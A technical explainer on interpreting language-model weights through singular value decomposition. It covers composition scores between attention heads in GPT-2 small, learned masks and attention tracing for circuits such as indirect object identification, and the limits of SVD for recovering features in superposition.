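The overlap score ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones, where $m$ is 64 in GPT-2 small. If the subspaces share exactly $k$ dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is $k$. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream would score about 5.3.

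The last expression is the numerator of the squared composition score without the singular values. Omitting them matters because a few dozen of the 4,096 terms often account for most of a high composition score, and those terms tend to involve large singular values. The projection kernel weights every direction in a subspace equally and, like the same paper's token lists, doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

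In a two-layer model without MLPs, the kernel was high only between the top induction head and the two leading previous-token heads. The composition score was high for just one of these pairs and relatively large for many other head pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, and checked whether the top pairs contained heads known to take part in indirect object identification. They repeated this with BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher if the known heads rank near the top. Simple composition multiplies the output matrix directly by the query, key or value matrix. The last two rows are general measures of similarity.

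| Method | GPT-2, query | GPT-2, key | GPT-2, value | GPT-2, average | BLOOM, average | Qwen2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simple composition | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
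| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

A quarter of GPT-2 small's heads counted as known, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The composition score barely beats that on average, which agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found. The projection kernel does clearly better for queries and keys. For values it does worse than three of the alternatives, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found its top value connections hard to interpret.

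The test is rough because it counts a real connection between two heads outside the known circuit as a mistake, and because Yamagiwa and colleagues added 12 of the 36 labels themselves, based on attention patterns. Their comparison also includes only the composition score for whole heads, not the component scores from *Talking Heads*.

The kernel's strongest connections include those from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to the keys of induction heads, which fits the idea that key composition uses many directions at once. The strongest connections also include those from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of mover head 9.6 and two backup mover heads. But the kernel can miss connections that use few directions, because each shared direction adds at most 1 to a score that can reach 64. Wang and colleagues had reported connections from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of inhibition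 heads, but these scored low on the kernel.

It also drew attention to head 4.7, which reads from directions that many earlier heads write to and writes to directions that many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this head often attends from a token to that same token, so it may relay information from earlier heads to later ones. It is unclear why such a relay would be useful, since anything an earlier head writes stays in the residual stream, where later heads can read it directly.

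## Can singular directions isolate the part of a component that performs a task?

Composition scores come from the weights alone, so they can't show which singular components a model uses on a particular task. Researchers have to run the model on prompts to find out. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi learn which components a model needs across a whole task, while Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University break down a single attention score on a single prompt.

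### Learning a mask over singular components

Ahmad and colleagues decompose the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and the input and output matrices of every MLP, with the biases folded in. This gives about 37,000 components with non-zero singular values. They give each component $k$ a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and adjust these values by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed.

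Deleting components outright can take later layers outside the range of inputs they saw in training, and the model may then fail for that reason alone. For OV and MLP matrices, a masked component therefore receives activations from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the real one and has a different answer. If $x$ is the activation on the real prompt and $x'$ is the activation on the corrupted one, the matrix outputs

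$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, \Big(v_k \cdot \big[m_k\, x + (1 - m_k)\, x'\big]\Big)\, u_k .$$

A component works normally when $m_k = 1$ and writes what it would have written on the corrupted prompt when $m_k = 0$. For QK components, a mask value of zero deletes the component instead. Ahmad and colleagues argue that corrupted activations would add a second, incompatible set of scores inside the same softmax.

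The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_m(y \mid x)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k |m_k| ,$$

where $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The first term penalises any change in the predictions. The second, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.00015$, charges the same price for every unit of mask, so a component survives only if it is worth that price.

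Ahmad and colleagues tested two tasks besides indirect object identification (IOI). In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make a later year. In the pronoun task, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They trained the masks on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts per task.

| Task | Components masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
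|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

On IOI, about 3,200 components remain after masking, and the model loses roughly one in nine of its correct answers. On the pronoun task, it loses almost none. The results are weakest on Greater-Than, where exact match is only a third. Exact match appears to measure how often the masked and full models make the same top prediction. Greater-Than prompts have many correct years, so a different prediction can still be correct, but without an accuracy figure, the claim that masking has minimal impact on this task is unsupported.

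The learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping either the components with the largest singular values or random components. Heads known to take part in IOI, especially the mover heads and their backups, had higher mask values than other heads.

### What the masks show about cause

The masks provide some causal evidence, because masking is an intervention. On IOI, the model makes mostly the same predictions with 91% of its components masked, so the remaining 9% must carry most of the information that distinguishes the real prompt from the corrupted one.

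The masked OV and MLP components still supply everything that the two prompts have in common, such as the sentence structure and the fact that a name should come next, so this doesn't mean that 9% of the components can perform the task on their own. For example, in the pronoun task, OV component 0 of head 11.7 has a mask value close to zero, even though its singular value is 22.07 and its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her". Its input along the read direction is nearly the same on prompts about men, where it averages 0.755, as on prompts about women, where it averages 0.774.

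Ahmad and colleagues correctly conclude that the component carries no signal that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. But it writes a vector of length about 17 on both, while the component most clearly selective for women, in head 10.9, writes one of length about 6 on prompts about women. The large component may well affect how likely the model is to output "she" in general. The mask can't detect such an effect, because a corrupted prompt that changes only the person's gender supplies nearly the same output for that component.

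A low mask value also doesn't show that a component is unused, because the L1 penalty discourages keeping two components when one is enough. In head 6.9 on the Greater-Than task, QK component 7 gives its highest score to the year's last two digits in 83% of prompts, and component 20 does so in 67%. Their average scores for that token are similar, at 4.3 and 4.9, but the mask value is 0.000007 for component 7 and 0.99 for component 20.

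*Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) supports this concern about redundancy. Nam et al. learned similar gates over whole attention heads in Llama 3 models and reported that the models contain several sparse sub-circuits, each sufficient for the task. A mask identifies one such sub-circuit, and a different training run could identify another.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on using singular directions, because gradient descent might find a sparse mask in many bases. Learning masks over a rotated basis of the same matrices would test this. Comparisons with the largest or with random singular components only show that the optimiser chooses well among singular components.

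### Three functions in head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues describe three separate functions in the QK matrix of mover head 9.6, each in its own component. (They number these from one.)

- Component 1, with a mask value of 0.53, gives the first token of the prompt a score 20 to 25 times larger than any other token's.
- Component 7, with a mask value of 0.64, separates people from actions. Names score +3.5 on average, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" score −4.4.
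- Component 28, with a mask value of 0.97, picks out names, and often scores them higher at their first mention than at their second.

The first of these isn't specific to the task, since the same pattern appears in the leading components of several other heads and on the Greater-Than task. Attention weights must add up to one, and heads often attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to.

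Component 7 has the clearest separation of the three. The label for component 28 fits less well because "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9, while a second mention of "Kevin" scores only 2.1. The component may respond to names and to something else about that part of the sentence. Ahmad and colleagues assigned these labels by looking at which tokens score highly on IOI prompts. The scores show what each component responds to on those prompts, but not what the head would do without it.

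Some of the labels for other heads have even weaker support. Component 20 of head 10.0 is said to favour the indirect object because it scores that name higher than the other name in 54–59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

### Swapping the pronoun signals

The pronoun task includes a direct causal test. For OV components that respond differently to men and women, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the input along the read direction with its average on prompts of the other gender, $a'_k$. They added the resulting change,

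$$\Delta = \sum_k c\,\sigma_k\,(a'_k - a_k)\,u_k ,$$

to the final residual stream. Here $a_k$ is the normal input and $c$ is an amplification factor. With $c = 1$, the components write what they would typically write for the other gender.

| Amplification | "he" prompts: lead of "he" (logits) | Switched to "she" | "she" prompts: lead of "she" (logits) | Switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
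| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

These interventions flip all predictions in both directions only when amplified, although the main text claims they do so "with perfect accuracy". Turning a typical "he" prompt into a typical "she" prompt would move the logit difference by about 5.4. Without amplification, the swap moves it by 3.6 on "he" prompts and 1.8 on "she" prompts, so these few components seem to carry a substantial share of the signal, about two thirds in the first case and a third in the second.

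Amplifying a direction adds little evidence that the model normally uses it. Adding enough of any direction that promotes "she" just before the unembedding will make the model output "she", whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines, and a mask can only rescale the directions it starts with. They analyse each matrix separately, which may hide interactions, and they tested only GPT-2 small. They also say that separating causal roles from correlation remains an open problem.

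### Breaking down one attention score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, ask why a head attends to a particular token. They use the QK expansion from earlier, with the biases included. A head with query bias $b_Q$ and key bias $b_K$ computes the score

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Appending a 1 to each token vector, $\tilde x = (x, 1)$, collects them into a single product:

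$$s_{ij} = \tilde x_i^\top\, \Omega\, \tilde x_j, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} W_Q^\top W_K & W_Q^\top b_K \\ b_Q^\top W_K & b_Q^\top b_K \end{pmatrix}.$$

$\Omega$ still has rank at most 64, so its SVD splits the score for any pair of tokens into 64 terms of the form $\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot \tilde x_i)(v_k \cdot \tilde x_j)$. Franco and Crovella hypothesize that when a head attends strongly to a token, a few large positive terms account for the score. They call this a sparse decomposition. The matrix doesn't have to be close to low rank for this to happen, because each term's size depends on the two tokens as well as on its singular value.

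To separate signal from noise, they discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and keep the rest. For example, if the terms are 5, 3, 0.9, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.2, the last four sum to −0.5. Including the 3 would make the sum positive, so the rule keeps 5 and 3.

In GPT-2 small, the rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often two or three. The results were similar on IOI prompts and ordinary text. But the rule keeps few terms even when they are noise, because it cancels negative terms against small positive ones. If the 64 terms were random draws from a normal distribution, and their total were one standard deviation above zero, the rule would keep only four or five.

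The singular components that the rule keeps are better evidence, because they show patterns that random components would not produce. Inhibition head 8.6 used the same six or so components across prompts. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one, which makes sense if it only has to detect that two positions are adjacent. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense if it has to compare whole tokens.

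### Tracing the IOI circuit

Each kept component gives two directions to look for in the residual stream, $u_k$ at the current token and $v_k$ at the attended one. Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along these directions and keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70% of the total. If one of those heads puts more than half of its attention on a single token, they repeat the process from that head.

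With all 64 components included for mover heads 9.9 and 10.0, many earlier heads seemed important and the known connections didn't stand out. Inhibition head 8.6 stood out clearly for both mover heads when only the components kept after filtering were used.

The trace covered 256 IOI prompts and started from the three main mover heads. When only the most frequent connections were kept, 52% of the traced heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the traced heads outside that circuit may be discoveries. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the inhibition head 8.6.

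Franco and Crovella tested individual connections between heads by subtracting the signal that one head sends to another or adding a second copy of it. With some exceptions, subtracting a signal reduced the model's preference for the correct name and adding one increased it. These changes were tiny. When an intervention altered only the receiving head's input, the residual stream before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

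As a control, they made the same changes using an equal number of the receiving head's other singular vectors, chosen at random. This matches the number of directions but not necessarily the size of the change. The kept components are the ones with large contributions, so removing the signal may simply be a larger change than removing the random directions.

### Relative attention

The softmax compares each token's score with the others, so a large score doesn't guarantee that a head attends to a token. A component that adds the same amount to every score has no effect on the attention weights. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore look for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

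The accompanying poster by Franco and Crovella, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as a token's score minus the mean score of the others:

$$R_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{l \le i,\; l \ne j} s_{il} .$$

This is linear in the scores, so it also splits into singular components. If $\bar x$ is the average of the other token vectors, each with its appended 1, then

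$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot \tilde x_i)\,\big(v_k \cdot (\tilde x_j - \bar x)\big).$$

It is also positive whenever the head gives token $j$ more than an equal share of its attention, $1/i$. In that case $e^{s_{ij}}$ exceeds the average of $e^{s_{il}}$ over the other tokens, which is at least the exponential of their average score. (The division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ doesn't affect the argument.)

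Consider a head with four components that can attend to three tokens. The table shows what each component adds to each score, after scaling.

| Component | "Mary" | "store" | "gave" | Relative attention to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The softmax gives "Mary" 95% of the attention. The 2024 rule uses only the "Mary" column, cancels 1 against −1, and keeps components 1 and 2. But deleting component 1 doesn't change the attention, because that component raises all three scores equally. The 2025 method keeps the fewest components whose relative attention adds up to the total of 5, in this case components 2 and 3. Deleting both cuts the attention on "Mary" to 11%.

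Relative attention only approximates the attention a token receives. A token's softmax weight depends mostly on the highest score among the other tokens, while relative attention subtracts their average score. If the scores were 10, 10 and −20, the first token's relative attention would be 15, even though it would receive only half of the attention.

With this method, Franco and Crovella could trace a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model, without corrupted prompts. They report that the subspaces are small, that the circuits perform comparably to those from other methods, and that intervening on the signals affects the model's performance. They also found signals that direct attention to the first token, a behaviour known as an attention sink. On IOI, these signals were on the attended token in GPT-2 and on the current token in Gemma-2-2B. Component 1 of head 9.6 may read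 such a signal.

### Circuits for individual prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replace the linear approximation with the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, lists every pairing of an earlier component with one of the head's singular directions. Each pair is a candidate signal: the part of that component's output that lies along that direction. ACC++ then:

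1. estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients as the inputs grow from zero to their actual values);
2. removes the candidate with the highest estimate and recalculates the head's attention;
3. repeats the removal until the weight falls below a threshold;
4. records the removed candidates as the signals that caused the attention, and traces backwards from the heads that sent them.

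ACC++ does this separately for the current token and for the tokens it could attend to. It recalculates only one head, so the whole model still runs just once.

The 2026 paper also gives a way to use a single QK matrix for each head in models with rotary position embeddings. If $T_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the query is $T_i W_Q x_i$. As long as $W_Q$ has full rank, it has a pseudoinverse $W_Q^+$ with $W_Q W_Q^+ = I$, so

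$$T_i W_Q\, x_i = W_Q\,\big(W_Q^+\, T_i\, W_Q\, x_i\big).$$

The rotation now acts on the token vector instead of the matrix. The same method works for keys and biases, so each head needs only one SVD. The dependence on position remains, because a fixed singular direction corresponds to a different direction in the original stream at each position.

The circuits are much smaller than those from the 2025 method. In the table, nodes are model components and edges are the signals between them, averaged over prompts.

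| Task and model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns, Gemma-2-2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronouns, GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

A smaller circuit is easier to study, but ACC++ can leave out real contributors because it stops once the attention falls below a threshold. In the example above, deleting component 2 alone cuts the attention on "Mary" from 95% to 47%. With a threshold of 50%, a search over components would stop there and miss component 3, which also favours "Mary". Franco and colleagues set the threshold with a heuristic and say that a principled rule is still missing.

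Removing the signals from a head's input shows by calculation that the head's attention depended on them, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer does. When Franco and colleagues removed subsets of the signals on IOI, this often had a measurable effect on performance while hardly changing the residual stream.

They also tried to label the signals automatically. For each signal, they found the pairs of tokens in ordinary text that activated it most, had a language model write a description, and tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often for those pairs than for random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance.

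### Different circuits for the same task

Franco and colleagues treated each prompt's circuit as a set of connections labelled with singular directions, and grouped prompts whose sets overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the IOI prompts split cleanly into two groups according to whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups based on the wording.

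Many signals were similar across GPT-2's two groups, but those received by mover head 9.9 were very different. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attended to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, this mechanism wasn't available, and head 9.9 relied on more general signals about sentence structure.

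This agrees well with Merullo and colleagues' finding that inhibition head 8.10 signals a name's position rather than the name itself. The wording of the labels is less certain because a language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive.

They repeated the comparison in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between syntactic distance and circuit distance. But four languages give only six pairs, and the pairs aren't independent.

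A mask trained on both name orders has to keep the components needed for either one, so it can describe a mechanism that no single prompt uses in full.

### Masks and tracing compared

| | Learned masks | Tracing with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One set of components for a task | A graph of signals for one prompt |
| Data needed | 1,000–2,000 prompts per task, with corrupted versions | One prompt |
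| Training needed | Gradient descent on about 37,000 mask values | None |
| Matrices decomposed | QK, OV and both MLP matrices | QK only |
| Causal evidence | The kept components preserve most of the model's predictions | Removing the signals breaks a head's attention |
| Main weakness | Misses redundant components and anything both prompts share | Doesn't explain what caused an MLP to write a signal |

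Masking and tracing provide nearly opposite kinds of causal evidence. A mask identifies components that are enough to preserve a behaviour when the rest carry the wrong information, while tracing identifies signals whose removal is enough to disrupt one step of that behaviour. A component can pass either test and fail the other. For example, if two components do the same job, a mask may keep only one, and ACC++ may have to remove both before the attention falls.

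Tracing is better for explaining one prediction, and its result doesn't depend on a choice of corrupted prompt. Masks cover more of the model. On Greater-Than, for example, the answer may depend heavily on computations inside the MLPs, which a method that only explains attention can't break down.

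## What can the SVD recover when features are in superposition?

Researchers can't check a language model's singular directions against its features, because nobody has a complete list of those features. They can do this in a small network whose features are known. Elhage and colleagues built such networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and a little algebra shows what the SVD returns for them.

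### A network with known features

The input to the toy model is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

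The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ contains one learned constant, or bias, per feature. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by feature importance.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and discards the rest. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. With the ReLU, what the network stores depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance with $m = 2$. When the features were always active, it again stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

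Sparsity lets two features share a single dimension with little error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reads the features back as $\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-h)$. If at most one feature is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, they cancel and both readings are zero, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always predicting zero for the second has an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear readout can't achieve this, because it never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

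The pentagon works in a similar way. Each direction has a dot product of −0.81 with each of the two directions furthest from it, and the ReLU removes this interference. Its dot product with each of its two neighbours is 0.31, which a negative bias can cancel. The bias also weakens the correct signal, and the trained network offsets this by making the directions slightly longer than unit length.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and $m = 30$, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

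$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}, \qquad \hat W_i = \frac{W_i}{\lVert W_i \rVert}.$$

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few values, including 3/4 for features arranged in tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. These shapes often occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes didn't interfere.

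Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this tidy geometry is partly specific to the toy model. Features in a language model differ in importance and frequency, and many are correlated. But the difficulties for the SVD don't depend on the exact shapes.

### Two overlapping features

Suppose that a matrix writes one feature along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length one, and their dot product is 0.6:

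$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The singular values are therefore $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.265$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.632$, and the write directions are

$$u_1 = \frac{(1.6,\ 0.8)}{1.789} \approx (0.894,\ 0.447), \qquad u_2 = \frac{(0.4,\ -0.8)}{0.894} \approx (0.447,\ -0.894).$$

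The singular directions are the normalised sum and difference of the two feature directions, so the SVD returns neither feature. The first, $u_1$, has a cosine similarity of 0.894 with both features, so someone who knew about only one of them could easily mistake it for a slightly noisy version of that feature.

The matrix hasn't lost any information, since the activation $h = (h_1, h_2)$ gives the two features' exact values as $h_1 - 0.75\,h_2$ and $1.25\,h_2$. The features aren't in superposition either, because there are only two of them and the plane has two dimensions. The SVD doesn't recover the feature directions only because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and the feature directions aren't.

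The SVD doesn't recover the two features even when their overlap is small. For two unit vectors with dot product $c > 0$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, and the singular directions are still the normalised sum and difference. With $c = 0.01$, the features are almost perpendicular, but each singular direction lies about 45 degrees from both of them. This is the near-tie problem from the first section. It arises here because the two features have equal strength. If the matrix writes one feature much more strongly than the other, the singular directions move closer to the features.

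The write directions and singular values also fit other sets of features. They depend only on

$$WW^\top = \sum_i W_i W_i^\top ,$$

and many sets of directions have the same sum. Two perpendicular features, with length 1.265 along $u_1$ and length 0.632 along $u_2$, would give the same singular values and write directions as the overlapping pair. In the toy model, the read directions would settle the matter, because each input coordinate is a known feature. A weight matrix in a language model has no such labels.

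A network sometimes stores only the sum of two features. When features $a$ and $b$ are correlated and the toy model has room for only one, it stores $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and discards $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The first component in the example above reads the same combination, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$. So a component that mixes two concepts may reflect a mixture that the model uses, or it may come from the decomposition. In the second case, the matrix also has a component for $a - b$, but when there are hundreds of components it is hard to know which one to look for.

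### Five features in a plane

Now take five unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart, as in the pentagon:

$$WW^\top = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \begin{pmatrix} \cos^2\theta_i & \cos\theta_i \sin\theta_i \\ \cos\theta_i \sin\theta_i & \sin^2\theta_i \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = 72^\circ \times i .$$

Both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.581$. Because they are equal, the SVD singles out no direction, and rounding errors or the details of the algorithm determine which pair of perpendicular directions the software returns.

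The arbitrary pair may also look meaningful. The five features lie on lines spaced 36 degrees apart, so every direction in the plane is within 18 degrees of one of them. Any singular direction the software returns will therefore have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with some feature, ignoring sign. Matches this close don't happen by chance in 768 dimensions, but they can when the directions being compared lie in a small subspace.

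Making one of the five vectors slightly longer breaks the tie. The first singular direction then aligns exactly with that feature. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, and no feature lies in that direction, so the SVD recovers one feature out of five.

### The limits set by rank and orthogonality

The number of singular components can't exceed the rank, so an SVD of the pentagon matrix returns at most two directions for five features. This would be true even if the features were as close to perpendicular as possible.

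Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the Welch–Rankin bound on how much features have to overlap once they outnumber the dimensions. Among $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$, at least one pair satisfies

$$|W_i \cdot W_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

For 10,000 features in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, the bound is about 0.035. The two-feature example shows that even an overlap this small can turn singular directions well away from the features if their strengths are similar.

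The SVD also treats a direction and its opposite as one. When two features share one dimension, $W = (1, -1)$, and the SVD returns a single component with singular value $\sqrt2$. Feature 1 lies at one end of its line and feature 2 at the other. Millidge and Black found fire and ice at opposite ends of a token list. We can't tell from the singular vector whether these are separate features that share a dimension because they rarely occur together, or the two extremes of one temperature feature.

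Features in superposition can still be recovered, but only with an assumption that the SVD doesn't use. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours in a plane, where red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red with values $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and a salmon with values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ land on the same point, so the point alone doesn't determine the colour. If every colour mixes at most two of the three primaries, salmon is ruled out and each point corresponds to only one colour.

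They also prove that a ReLU decoder like the one in the toy model can tell, with high probability, which features are active in a random input. This holds when the feature directions are well spread and the average number of active features is at most roughly $m / \log n$. The SVD of the weights can't exploit sparsity, because $WW^\top$ is the same whether the features are active 1% of the time or always. Methods that assume sparsity, or that don't require orthogonal directions, can return more directions than the rank of $W$.

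### Flat spectra and the number of features

Superposition can also flatten a spectrum. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^4 - n \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

The squared singular values add up to $n$, because each column has length one. With that total fixed, the sum of the fourth powers is smallest when all the singular values are equal. So the total overlap is lowest exactly when all $m$ singular values equal $\sqrt{n/m}$, as in the pentagon. The toy model's regular shapes often reach this minimum, even though the ReLU makes some overlaps harmless and the model therefore doesn't minimise total overlap directly. For example, if it stores 60 features in 30 dimensions as opposite pairs, all 30 singular values are $\sqrt2$.

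Suppose each of those 60 features is active on 2% of inputs. A typical input activates only one or two of them, yet the matrix has full rank and no small singular values to drop. A slowly decaying spectrum therefore doesn't show that a layer does something complicated on each input. It doesn't show that the layer contains many features either, because the spectrum of an untrained attention head is also fairly even.

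Correlated features can have the opposite effect. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) considers features that tend to occur together, with a covariance matrix close to low rank. The best linear reconstruction is then the projection onto the top $m$ principal components, and overlap between features helps because each feature provides evidence about the others. The paper finds this linear superposition, with clusters of related features, in ReLU networks that have few dimensions or are trained with a penalty on large weights. Natural text contains many correlations, so there is no reason to expect perfectly flat spectra in language models.

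Rank is therefore a poor way to count features. If each feature has one direction and the matrix writes nothing else, the number of features is at least the rank, but it could be far higher. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that the fractions $D_i$ from the toy model add up to no more than the rank, so rank limits the total space that features share.

In the toy model, the squared singular values give a better count of the represented features than the rank does. Their sum equals the sum of the features' squared lengths, which is about one for each represented feature and about zero for the rest. In the pentagon, for example, the sum is $2.5 + 2.5 = 5$. Elhage and colleagues use this sum to estimate how many features the network has learned. The estimate works only because they know that represented features have a length of about one. Doubling every weight in a matrix would quadruple the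 sum without adding a feature.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) avoids this problem by using a participation ratio of the features' lengths, which equals $k$ if $k$ features have the same length and the others have length zero. The ratio can exceed $m$ and doesn't depend on the overall scale. But calculating it requires already knowing the feature directions, so it can't be used on a language model.

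### Measuring superposition with entropy

In a real network, the directions have to come from somewhere else. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, get them from a sparse autoencoder, which turns a layer's $N$ activations into a longer list of $D$ feature activations. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of entry $i$ on sample $s$, the measure is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

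This is Roy and Vetterli's formula for effective rank, with feature activations in place of singular values. An effective rank can't exceed the layer's number of dimensions, $N$, but $F$ can, because the autoencoder can have many more than $N$ features. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, and take $\psi > 1$ as a sign of superposition.

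They had first tried counting eigenvalues, but abandoned this because a covariance matrix of the activations has rank at most $N$, so it can't be used to find more features than there are neurons. This holds for the layer's own activations, but not always for the autoencoder's outputs, because a ReLU can raise the rank. In the example with two features in one dimension, $h$ is a single number, but the outputs $\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-h)$ have a covariance matrix of rank two. An eigenvalue count can therefore exceed $N$ once a nonlinear step has separated the features.

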